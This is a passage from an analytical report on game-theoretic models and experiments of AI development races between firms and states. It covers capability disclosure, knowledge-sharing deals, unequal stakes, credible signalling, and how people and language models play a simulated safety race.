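If the states know that they are equally capable, working out each one's best reply shows that both choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), or total safety if that is 1 or more. With an enmity of 0.9, they choose total safety when *m* is 2, but the chance of disaster is 63 per cent when *m* is 6 and 89 per cent when it is 20. Knowing that a race is level is therefore dangerous only if a small cut in safety has a large effect on who wins.

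Knowing that one state is well ahead makes the race safer. With *m* at 6 and the same enmity, the chance of disaster is 63 per cent when the states are level, 46 per cent when one leads by half a unit of capability, and 10 per cent when it leads by a full unit.

Making capabilities public therefore raises the risk in close races and lowers it in uneven ones. When capabilities are private, weak states take the most risk and strong ones the least, as in the original model. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that secrecy becomes safer than openness once *m* exceeds about 6.

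They conclude that openness is best early on, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy is best in the final stages. Their example is research on the atomic bomb, which they think became more decisive as the uncertainty fell. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. But a government following this advice would have to recognize the change as it happened, and it could hardly take back what it had already disclosed.

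Their other historical examples give the model limited support. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles, and the United States believed it was behind and began a rapid build-up. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this. But by their own account, the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew of its mistake. They also cite the launch of Sputnik in 1957, which revealed Soviet progress and led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. This fits the prediction that close rivals speed up when they learn how close they are, but a failed satellite launch wouldn't have been a shared disaster.

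### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share some of its knowledge in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another preliminary draft, takes this idea from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which shares civilian nuclear knowledge with countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

In their model, two states accumulate discoveries in AI, each of which brings an immediate benefit. At some unknown point, one more discovery produces "transformative AI", which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other. Research costs money and occasionally causes an accident that hurts both states. Under the proposed deal, the laggard does no research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing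 permanently.

The laggard gains knowledge without doing the research. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is doing research. But both sides accept the deal only if the gap between them is the right size, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect". In one example, they agree when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. If the leader is three or more ahead, it would rather race than share because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

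In this example, higher stakes make a deal possible. If the penalty for losing is 4, the leader is willing to share when it is no more than two discoveries ahead, but if the penalty is only 1, it won't share at any gap. So even if the winner of the AI race takes everything, that alone doesn't show that a deal is impossible.

Paying the laggard to stop would be simpler, but the arrangement may not last. The gap would widen as the leader made more discoveries, until the laggard could no longer catch up and the leader had no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresaw this would start racing before the gap grew too large, and a leader that expected this might never start paying. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

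Stafford and Trager also test the deal with weaker monitoring. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret, although an accident would expose it. In another, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the deal requires it to hand over one discovery at fixed intervals. In both versions, a deal is still possible for some parameter values. They don't solve a version in which both states can cheat unseen, which may be closer to the position of the United States and China.

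The deal limits the race more than the danger, because the leader continues its research and the deal doesn't require it to slow down or take more care. The laggard also has to let its rival reach transformative AI first, in exchange for benefits that the leader could stop providing once it got there. In the nuclear case, the leading states already had the weapons when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the others weren't giving up a chance to be first.

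It is also unclear how much the exchange of knowledge contributed to the treaty's success. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, but they acknowledge that security guarantees from allies also helped. They cite research suggesting that civilian assistance made some countries more likely to seek weapons, and other research suggesting that the prospect of assistance persuaded some to join the treaty.

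### Which claims depend on public news

Most of the arms-race argument doesn't depend on public learning, since claims 1, 2, 3 and 5 could all be true of developers that learn nothing from one another. The exception is the part of claim 4 about close contests, because developers can't respond to how close a race is unless they have some idea of each other's progress.

Some of the strongest objections to the argument depend on public learning. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firms stop at the ceiling because each knows that the other sees the same danger. Private warnings can undermine this reasoning, as they did for labs A and B. Shared bad news about the danger makes claim 2 less likely to be true. Shared good news makes both labs more willing to continue, and if they have seen no warning signs only by luck, both will be wrong.

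The table shows how making each kind of news public affects restraint.

| Model | What becomes public | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Labs A and B | Warnings of danger | Easier after a warning, harder after a quiet period |
| Strategic experimentation | Results of trying the technology | Easier, so much so that players experiment too little |
| Choi and colleagues, if firms share test results | Whether each product passed its test | Easier in both examples |
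| Stafford and colleagues | Ways to make the technology safer | Harder if the improvement leads states to deploy a riskier version |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | A rival's progress | Harder, because firms disclose sooner |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each state's capability | Easier if luck matters a lot, harder if a small lead decides the race |
| Stafford and Trager | Whether each side is keeping the deal | Easier, but a deal can survive if one side can't check |

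The results on progress seem to conflict with *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where revealing hidden capabilities sooner can only help firms hold back. Stafford and Trager attribute such disagreements partly to whether states can respond to what they learn about each other, which one-shot models rule out. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help if developers have already agreed on a limit and can respond to a breach. Without such an agreement, the same information may lead two close rivals to speed up.

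## Developers with unequal stakes, leads and beliefs

Most of the models so far keep the question simple by assuming that developers differ only in how far each has got. *GT-HarmBench* covers only symmetric games, partly because unequal ones mix the problem of whether to cooperate with differences in power or information. But one developer may gain more than its rivals from leading, lose more in a disaster, be further ahead or think the danger is smaller. These differences have separate effects, and some make a race safer.

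### An eager firm and a cautious one

This report's own example, with invented numbers, extends the model of irreversible stopping in *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh. As in their model, two firms start level and advance at the same speed, and each sees immediately when the other stops. The hazard rate is 0.1e^(0.4*t*) when the frontier is at *t*. A firm's profits grow at a rate *a* as its own technology advances and fall at a rate of 0.2 as its rival's advances. The rate *a* is 0.3 for the cautious firm and 0.6 for the eager firm. Both know the danger, so the cautious firm is cautious only because it has less to gain.

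A firm whose rival has stopped continues until the hazard, 0.1e^(0.4*t*), equals *a*. The cautious firm (*a* = 0.3) would stop at *t* = ln 3/0.4 = 2.75, and the eager firm (*a* = 0.6) at *t* = ln 6/0.4 = 4.48. Two firms of the same kind stop together at these levels. The cumulative hazard up to level *T* is 0.25(e^(0.4*T*) − 1), which is 0.5 at 2.75 and 1.25 at 4.48. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent, with two cautious firms and 1 − e^(−1.25), or 71 per cent, with two eager ones.

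Now suppose one firm is cautious and the other is eager. If the cautious firm stopped first, the eager firm would carry on alone to 4.48. If the cautious firm stays in until its rival stops, or until 4.48 at the latest, it faces no more danger than if it had stopped first, and it has better technology to sell. The cautious firm therefore never stops first, so the eager firm can't expect to race alone.

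If the eager firm stops before 2.75, the cautious firm continues to 2.75 anyway, so the eager firm loses profits without reducing the danger. If it stops at 2.75 or later, the cautious firm follows at once, so the eager firm effectively chooses when both stop. Its profits grow at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 while both advance, so it stops when the hazard reaches 0.4, at ln 4/0.4 = 3.47. By then the cumulative hazard is 0.75, which gives a 53 per cent chance of disaster.

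The eager firm would not stop at 3.47 against an equally eager rival, because the rival would go on to 4.48 without it. It can stop against the cautious firm without losing ground. None of these levels depends on the discount rate.

The cautious firm accepts more risk than it would with a rival like itself, but it has no better option. With a discount rate of 0.1, its expected value is 7.4 times its initial profit per unit of time if it waits for the eager firm to stop, compared with 4.6 times if it stops alone at 2.75.

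Claim 3, that racing goes past the point all the developers would choose together, is harder to apply here. The cautious firm would like both to stop at the start, while the eager firm would most like both to stop at 3.47. Stopping together before 3.47 would benefit both only if the cautious firm paid the eager one to accept it.

### Whether the most reckless developer sets the pace

In the example, the eager firm determines when the race ends, but it stops earlier than it would against a rival like itself. This partly supports the common view that the most reckless developer sets the pace because holding back is too risky for the others. In general, the race ends when the hazard reaches the cautious firm's *a* or the eager firm's *a* minus 0.2, whichever is larger. The table shows the results when the cautious firm's *a* is 0.3.

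| Eager firm's *a* | Race ends with a cautious rival | Race ends with an equally eager rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.75 (39% chance of disaster) | 3.47 (53%) |
| 0.6 | 3.47 (53%) | 4.48 (71%) |
| 0.9 | 4.86 (78%) | 5.49 (86%) |

In the first row, the more eager firm makes no difference, since two cautious firms would also stop at 2.75. The last row fits the common view better, because the cautious firm follows its rival far beyond its own preferred limit.

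The common view is right if neither firm can see the other stop. In that case, the eager firm does better to continue until the hazard reaches 0.6, whether or not its rival has stopped. Stopping wouldn't reduce the danger while the rival is still active, and if the rival has stopped, further progress still raises profits by more than the hazard takes away. The eager firm therefore continues to at least 4.48, and the chance of disaster is at least 71 per cent. Both stopping at 4.48 is an equilibrium, but so is both stopping at any later level, because neither gains by stopping before the other.

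The view is also right if the cautious firm has already left the race. If that firm stops at 2.75, on principle or because a regulator makes it, the eager firm carries on to 4.48 and the chance of disaster rises from 53 to 71 per cent.

A safety-minded developer could use this result to justify staying at the frontier, but it would be assuming that its own work adds no danger as long as a rival is equally advanced. If two active developers create more danger than one, staying in could do more harm than good. The rival would also have to know that the safety-minded developer really would stop, but a developer that simply wanted to race could give the same justification.

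### Unequal losses from disaster

So far, a disaster costs each firm only its future profits. Suppose a firm also counts an outside loss *K*, such as harm to the public. Let *V* be the value of its future profits if development stopped now. If its rival has stopped, the firm continues only while *aV* is greater than the hazard times (*V* + *K*), so it stops when the hazard reaches *a*/(1 + *K*/*V*). If *K* equals *V*, an eager firm would stop at a hazard of 0.3 instead of 0.6, just as the cautious firm does.

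However, greater concern about disaster doesn't make a firm more willing to stop first. Even if the cautious firm cared only about avoiding disaster, it would wait for its eager rival to stop at 3.47, because if it left earlier, the rival would continue to 4.48.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan goes further and argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when players deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the other player gets a share *S*. Otherwise both lose *D*. A player that holds back therefore faces the same expected loss, (1 − π)*D*, from its rival's system as it would from its own. The loss cancels out of the comparison, and being first is better whenever

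*V* > *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

If *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *S* is 0, each player would rather be first once AGI is worth more than 12.5. If *D* is 100, deploying has a positive expected payoff only when AGI is worth more than 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, players deploy even though their expected payoff is negative. This range, which Tan calls the "suicide region", grows as the disaster gets worse.

The loss cancels because Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. In the stopping model it doesn't cancel, because a developer that stops can make its rival stop too. It also wouldn't cancel if the developer that caused the disaster lost more than the other. If the first to deploy lost 100 and the other lost 60, the threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 22.5. Legal liability could help by creating such a difference, but only if a developer expected to still exist when it had to pay.

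*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* assumes instead that only a player that wins or ties bears the risk of disaster, which depends on how often that player chose the unsafe action. The loser gets no final prize but, like a firm that waits in the model by Choi and colleagues, isn't harmed by its rival's unsafe choices.

### Unequal leads

In the one-shot contests, a bigger lead allows a team to take more care, but in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, it makes the leader less willing to wait for its rival. The greater the danger, the larger the lead at which it will still wait. The earlier example had α at 2, β at 1, a discount rate of 3 and safety advancing at half the firms' top speed. Suppose the leader is on the safety threshold and compares waiting with racing forever. If the constant hazard above the threshold is 0.6, the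 paper's formulas imply that the leader waits only if its profits are less than about 14 per cent higher than the follower's. If the hazard is 0.9, it waits as long as its profits are less than about 2.4 times the follower's. At a hazard of 1 or more, it waits however far ahead it is.

The follower can't help by slowing down too, because that would make the leader less willing to wait for it, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. They also find that if the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, a leader already above it may race a little further before pausing.

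A firm can also lead in sales instead of capability. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) extends its model to AI providers with different costs, some of which they can reduce by investing in safety. A provider with lower basic costs than its rivals sells more, so it gains more from investing in safety and invests more. In one version of the formula, a provider that sells twice as much aims for a level of protection 41 per cent higher. A small provider may invest nothing of its own. This supports the idea that market leaders can be more careful, but only about harms that cost them money.

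### Unequal estimates of the danger

Developers with the same stakes may still disagree about how dangerous their technology is. In 2016, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgment, the most optimistic one goes ahead, even when the others are right to hold back.

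Suppose releasing a system would have a value of −1 for everyone. Each developer estimates this value with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1, and releases the system if its estimate is above zero. A single developer would release it by mistake 16 per cent of the time. With five developers, at least one would do so 58 per cent of the time. If the five acted on the average of their estimates, they would release it about 1 per cent of the time.

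No developer in this example gains by being first, so the unilateralist's curse can support the part of claim 4 about the number of developers even without competition.

The curse is weaker if developers learn from one another's restraint. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and each of five developers has a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. A developer whose test finds no danger puts the chance that the system is safe at 80 per cent. If it realizes that the other four are holding back because their tests found danger, it should lower that estimate to 1.5 per cent. In practice it may not know why they are holding back, or it may think its own test is better.

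When firms can see each other stop, the curse can be weaker even if neither changes its beliefs. In the stopping model, suppose both firms have an *a* of 0.3, but an optimist thinks the hazard is only half as large as a pessimist does. Each knows what the other believes. Alone, the optimist would continue to 4.48. With the pessimist still in the race, the optimist would like both to stop once it thinks the hazard is above 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is when the pessimist thinks it is above 0.2. But the pessimist won't follow the optimist in stopping until its own estimate reaches 0.3, so the optimist waits until then, and both stop at 2.75.

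The pessimist has less influence over a more extreme optimist. If the optimist's estimate of the hazard were a fifth of the pessimist's, both would continue to 4.02. If developers could not see each other stop, even the milder optimist would continue to at least 4.48. The curse is therefore strongest for a single irreversible act, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model, and weaker in a race where the optimist can see and influence what others do.

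Tan describes another effect of differing beliefs, the "saviour's trap", in which a developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's deploys sooner the more it fears a disaster. Suppose a developer believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.75. If *D* is 100 and the other values are as before, the value of AGI above which it prefers to be first falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If *D* is 200, that threshold falls to zero, so the developer would rather be first however little AGI were worth.

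Tan presents this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the developer here is confident that it is safer than its rival, rather than confident about the technology. In the example with *D* at 100, if both developers agreed on which was safer, the less safe one would wait until AGI was worth 20. Both rush only if each thinks it is the safer one, and at most one can be right. Tan cites Amodei's argument that Anthropic should be at the frontier to influence safety standards, and Musk's founding of xAI as a corrective to its competitors.

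### Why a claim to be responsible may not be credible

A developer could reassure its rivals by convincing them that it will stop when it should. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses signalling theory to examine such claims. A signal is anything others can observe and draw conclusions from, including ethics principles, audits and what a company conspicuously fails to do. Others learn little from a promise to behave well if a developer with no such intention would make the same promise. Even when its writers are sincere, the promise may be a poor guide to what the company will do.

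In the stopping model, an eager firm can gain by passing for a cautious one. Suppose two eager firms have reached 3.47 and the discount rate is 0.1. If each knows the other is eager, both continue to 4.48, and each has an expected value of 9.2 times its current profit. If one firm has convinced the other that it is cautious, the other stops, expecting it to stop too. The deceiving firm instead continues alone, which raises its expected value to 11.1 times current profit and lowers the other firm's to 5.2.

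A cautious firm also wants its rival to believe that it is cautious, because its expected payoff is 10 if an eager rival stops at 3.47 and 6.9 if the rival continues to 4.48. Cautious and eager firms would both say they were cautious, so an eager rival would learn nothing from the claim.

Rosenstock argues that a signal can still work if it is hard to fake or costly enough to send. A slow gazelle can't easily imitate the high leaps that gazelles make when they see a predator, but harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. In the example, a firm could prove that it was cautious by giving up a quarter of its future profits. This would raise a cautious firm's expected payoff from 6.9 to 7.5 but lower an eager firm's from 9.2 to 8.3, so only a cautious firm would do it. Giving up a tenth wouldn't prove anything, because an eager firm would also give up that much to deceive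 its rival.

A quarter of future profits is a very high price, so developers would do better with signals that are easy for honest companies to send and hard for others to fake. Publishing a set of principles is about equally easy whatever a company intends. A company that has stopped its training runs can easily let an outsider confirm this, and the confirmation is impossible to fake if the outsider can see all of the company's computing power. Accepting an audit of safety practices falls in between, because a company could pass it and still race.

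Signals can also lose their value over time. Rosenstock warns that once people reward a measure, companies will learn to do well on it without becoming safer. Companies can also mislead with true statements, for instance by publicizing a good result on one test and leaving out a bad result on a related one.

Rosenstock describes earlier work with O'Connor in which apologies that require a sacrifice or are hard to fake help cooperation survive in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The apologies help only if the same players meet often enough and some are willing to take the first risk. Developers have many chances to build a record on audits and incident reports, but a rival has no earlier example by which to judge a decision to stop for good.

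### Firms and states

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximizing firms, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Whether they do depends partly on whose losses a government counts. A company's owners can lose only what they have invested, apart from what they suffer as members of the public. A government that cared about its citizens' lives would count much larger losses. By the formula above, if it valued those lives at nine times what it stood to gain, it would stop at a tenth of the hazard a profit-maximizing firm would accept.

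But a government may care more about its own power than about its citizens, and even one that cares about all its citizens may ignore foreigners. Having more to protect therefore doesn't necessarily make states more cautious than firms.

States may also value second place differently from firms. The firms in the stopping model lose profits only gradually when a rival advances. Tan models states and assumes that the second to develop AGI gets almost nothing, because the first will dominate it militarily and economically. In the earlier example, where *S* is 0, players want to be first once AGI is worth more than 12.5. If second place brought a quarter of the value, the threshold would be 25. At 40 per cent, the threshold would be 62.5.

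The value of second place also determines how much a developer has to trust its rival. Suppose an eager firm at 3.47 can either stop there or race on to 4.48, and doesn't know whether its rival is cautious or eager. It should stop if it is a little over 80 per cent sure that its rival is cautious. A state that expected to lose everything if its rival kept going would need to be a little over 90 per cent sure.

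Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that can retaliate after a nuclear attack can expect to survive by waiting, so a more destructive war gives both sides a stronger reason not to start one. He argues that waiting doesn't protect a state in an AGI race, because a rival's failure would be as disastrous for it as its own. This is true if the rival will deploy regardless. But if each state can see the other stop and would stop in response, waiting does offer protection, and a worse disaster gives both a stronger reason to hold back.

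## Whether people, firms and language models play as predicted

An equilibrium describes what developers will do only if they find it. In most of the models so far, each developer finds it by working out what its rivals will do, knowing that they are doing the same. Real developers may instead copy whatever seems to work, act out of habit or misjudge the odds.

### Copying what pays

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models 100 developers that imitate one another instead of reasoning, and that meet in pairs to race. A developer that follows safety procedures pays a cost each round and moves at speed 1, while one that ignores them pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. Each pair shares the round's revenue in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. A developer that always ignores safety loses everything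 with probability *p*, and one that ignores it half the time runs half that risk. Inspectors may also catch a developer working unsafely, and it then earns nothing for that round.

Each developer follows one of three strategies. It is always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, which means that it starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. From time to time a developer compares its average payoff with that of another. If the other earns *d* more, it switches to the other's strategy with probability

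1/(1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where β measures how closely imitation follows success. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. Nobody predicts what anyone else will do.

Suppose first that the prize is close and much larger than the revenue earned along the way. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so winning sooner is worth more. If the unit is the prize divided by the number of rounds in a safe race, two safe developers get ½ each and two unsafe ones get *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each. If only one is unsafe, it gets *s*(1 − *p*) and the other gets nothing. The table shows the payoffs when *s* is 1.5.

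| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Game | Copying favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.60 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.23 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | Stag hunt | Safe |

Copying favours the risk-dominant strategy, which is the unsafe one if *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent in the table. When *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33 per cent, developers do better if all are safe. Between these values, copying leads them to the unsafe outcome, which is worse for everyone, as described in claim 3.

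Between 67 and 78 per cent, universal safety is a Nash equilibrium, and developers that reasoned about each other might agree on it. Imitators end up unsafe anyway, because the unsafe strategy does so well against a safe one. The conditional strategy doesn't prevent this, because by the time a developer using it copies an unsafe rival, the rival is already ahead and will win the prize.

Han and colleagues find that the thresholds stay the same if a setback also hurts the rival. With more developers in each race, unsafe conduct spreads at higher levels of risk, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. This supports claim 4, on the number of developers.

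If the prize is far away, revenue along the way matters more, and the conditional strategy does well because it soon matches an unsafe rival's speed. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in this case. With their values for revenue and cost and no inspections, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones if *p* is below 50 per cent. Yet the conditional strategy displaces the unsafe one whenever *p* is above 25 per cent, so between those values developers act safely even though they would earn more if both were unsafe.

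This result seems to depend on an oddity in the payoffs. A conditional developer that faces an unsafe rival ignores safety in almost every round, but its payoff includes no risk of a setback. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the 25 per cent threshold would rise to 50 per cent, and the range in which developers are too careful would disappear.

Imitation also needs examples. The developers in this model can compare average payoffs over many races, including those that ended in a setback. But only a few companies are building frontier AI, and this is their first race. If they see only developers that haven't yet had a setback, they will notice the speed but not the risk, and unsafe conduct will spread however large *p* is.

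### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of this race online. Participants played in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, each player chose either a safe move, which advanced their company 1 step, or an unsafe move, which advanced it 1.5, and then saw the other's choice. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

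The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned 0.6 to 2.4 units a round, with the Deadlock payoffs described earlier. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. When the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had played unsafe in two-thirds of the rounds had a 40 per cent chance of ending up with nothing.

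Domingos and Han look for equilibria among the three strategies above and a fourth that opens with an unsafe move and then copies the rival. If the maximum risk is 10 or 60 per cent, both players always make unsafe moves in equilibrium. If it is 90 per cent, both use the conditional strategy that starts safe, so neither ever makes an unsafe move.

The reason for the change is peculiar to this game, in which losing narrowly can be better than tying. Suppose a rival is always unsafe and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who is also always unsafe ties and earns 50 + 9 × 2 = 68, but has a 90 per cent chance of losing it all, so the expected payoff is 6.8. A player who starts safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, but earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 with no risk of losing it.

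Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. From the second round on, they chose the unsafe move 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. The equilibrium rates are 100 per cent at the two lower risk levels and 0 per cent at the highest. People therefore took fewer risks than predicted at the two lower levels and many more at the highest.

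Domingos and Han had planned to compare the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and found no significant difference. They added the 10 per cent group later. Its members played unsafe significantly more often, but 69 per cent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. Attitude to risk, measured by participants' choice among six gambles, didn't predict how they played.

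The best predictor of whether a player would choose the unsafe move was the rival's last move. In one regression, the odds were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen the unsafe move rather than the safe one. Players were therefore also more likely to play safe after the rival had, which fits the assumption in many of the models that developers respond to each other. Domingos and Han warn that the association may not be causal, because each move depends on everything that happened before it.

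The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe move if both players had just played safe, but this result is barely significant and depends on controlling for the player's first move. In the same regression, players who had just made an unsafe move were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead. In a simpler regression without these distinctions, being ahead also has a slightly positive effect on unsafe play.

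An evolutionary model with the four strategies matches the data best when imitation hardly depends on success and players often try strategies at random. But those conditions push the four strategies toward equal numbers, which would produce unsafe moves about half the time whatever the risk, so the good fit is little evidence of why people played as they did.

The experiment also leaves out the shared danger, so it can't show whether people would race towards a disaster that would ruin both players. It can show that people don't simply play the equilibrium, and that they respond more to a rival than to the stated risk.

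### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, again including Domingos and Han, put language models in the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows the percentage of unsafe moves for five of the models, for people, and for the evolutionary model when imitation follows success closely.

| Player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
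|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99 | 98 | 2 |
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

None of the five models comes close to the predicted drop at the highest risk. The Gemini models choose the unsafe move less often as the risk rises, but still choose it more than half the time when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. GPT-5 nano is cautious at every level, and its choices hardly change with the risk. These figures come from only ten races for each model at each level.

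Claude Opus 5 comes closer to a clear strategy. It was unsafe in almost every move when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and in almost none when it was 90. Its average of 33 per cent unsafe moves over the first five rounds suggests that it was also safe when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, where the equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. If so, its two copies did what was best for them jointly. Two players who are always safe expect 59 units each at all three risk levels, while two who are always unsafe expect 61 when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 27 when it is 60 and 7 when it is 90. But real developers have to allow for rivals that think differently, which is much less of a concern when a model plays its own copy.

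GPT-5.4 nano chose the unsafe move about as often as people did, but its choices depended much less on the rival's last move. Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each player's next move. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the information the program used to predict people, but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 nano. People's play also varied far more. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while 95 per cent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three.

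It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not in the table. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when updating the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. When the prompt spelled out the immediate consequences of each move, the share of unsafe moves rose from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game was the same.

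For some models, instructions mattered far more than the stakes. Changing the maximum risk moved the share of unsafe moves by less than 10 percentage points for the two GPT models in the table, although it moved Claude Opus 5's share from one extreme to the other. Pham and colleagues also varied the prompt to give the company's executive one of six attitudes to risk. Across the seven models they tested with these prompts, changing the attitude from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe moves by between 51 and 98 percentage points. A company that used such a model to simulate its rivals could therefore get almost any answer by changing a sentence in the prompt.

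Races with three to five players don't settle claim 4 either. GPT-5 nano made unsafe moves 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five. For GPT-5.4 nano, the share stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. Pham and colleagues don't attribute these differences to group size, because an extra player also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt.

These results are evidence about particular models and prompts, not about how the people who run AI companies would behave. They do show that players can race at similar rates while responding to quite different things. A regulator that knew only how often developers cut corners therefore couldn't tell whether more transparency about rivals would change their behavior.

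### Whether followers give up

Staying in costs nothing in the laboratory races above, so they can't test the prediction that followers give up, but experiments on patent races can. The theory these experiments test comes mainly from *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987). In its main model, as in Vickers's tug-of-war, leaders try harder than followers and close rivals try hardest.

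In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2002) had people play a multi-stage race based on this model. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. If followers had given up as the gap widened, the race should have turned into a monopoly, but it didn't. Tied players did invest more near the end, as predicted. But players in general invested more as they made progress, so the rivalry may not have been the cause. In the working-paper version, Zizzo concludes that the evidence gives the theory "only limited support".

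The results fit the theory better when the race has no final prize. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races that continue indefinitely and offer one prize after another, which is closer to a market in which developers keep releasing new models. In theory, small changes in costs or prizes determine whether the firms keep competing or one of them takes a permanent lead. The players reacted much less to such changes than the theory predicts. In most versions of the experiment, the race tended towards a lasting leader, with less research overall. Breitmoser and colleagues report that investment was highest when rivals were close.

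To explain this, they modify the Markov perfect equilibrium so that players make mistakes. In this quantal response model, a player chooses better options more often than worse ones but doesn't always choose the best. A small change in payoffs then causes a small change in behavior, whereas in an exact equilibrium it can turn a contest into an uncontested win.

This matters for all the thresholds in the earlier sections. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, for example, racing stops being an equilibrium once the effective hazard passes a cutoff. If real developers behave like the players in these experiments, a higher hazard would make restraint more common, but some developers would still race above the cutoff and some would hold back below it. And if a single breach can set off a permanent race, even an occasional mistake could start one.

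A more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, supports the standard prediction. Effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers, and players who started behind were less likely to win. The experiment also let knowledge leak from one player to the other. Players invested more after a round in which they had benefited from a leak, so learning from a rival seems to have encouraged them to compete.

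The form of the reward may explain some of the disagreement. In *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, Klein and Schmutzler (2021) compared two ways of rewarding effort over more than one period. When players competed for a small prize in each period, those who had fallen behind tried harder than leaders who had made the same effort in the first period, which Klein and Schmutzler call a revenge effect. When players competed for a single large prize that also depended on past performance, those who had fallen behind were intimidated.

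These experiments suggest that AI laggards will give up more readily if everyone believes the race has one winner, and will fight back if there is always another model to sell. Patent-race theory agrees on the first point, but it leaves out revenge as a motive for fighting back because it assumes that firms care only about profit. However, the participants were spending small sums, and a company's board may be harder to provoke than an individual player.

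### What happened in disk drives

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely see how far each firm has got. Disk drives are an exception because a drive's storage capacity is a simple measure of who is ahead. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) used the disk drive industry to test whether a firm's position affects its decision to innovate.

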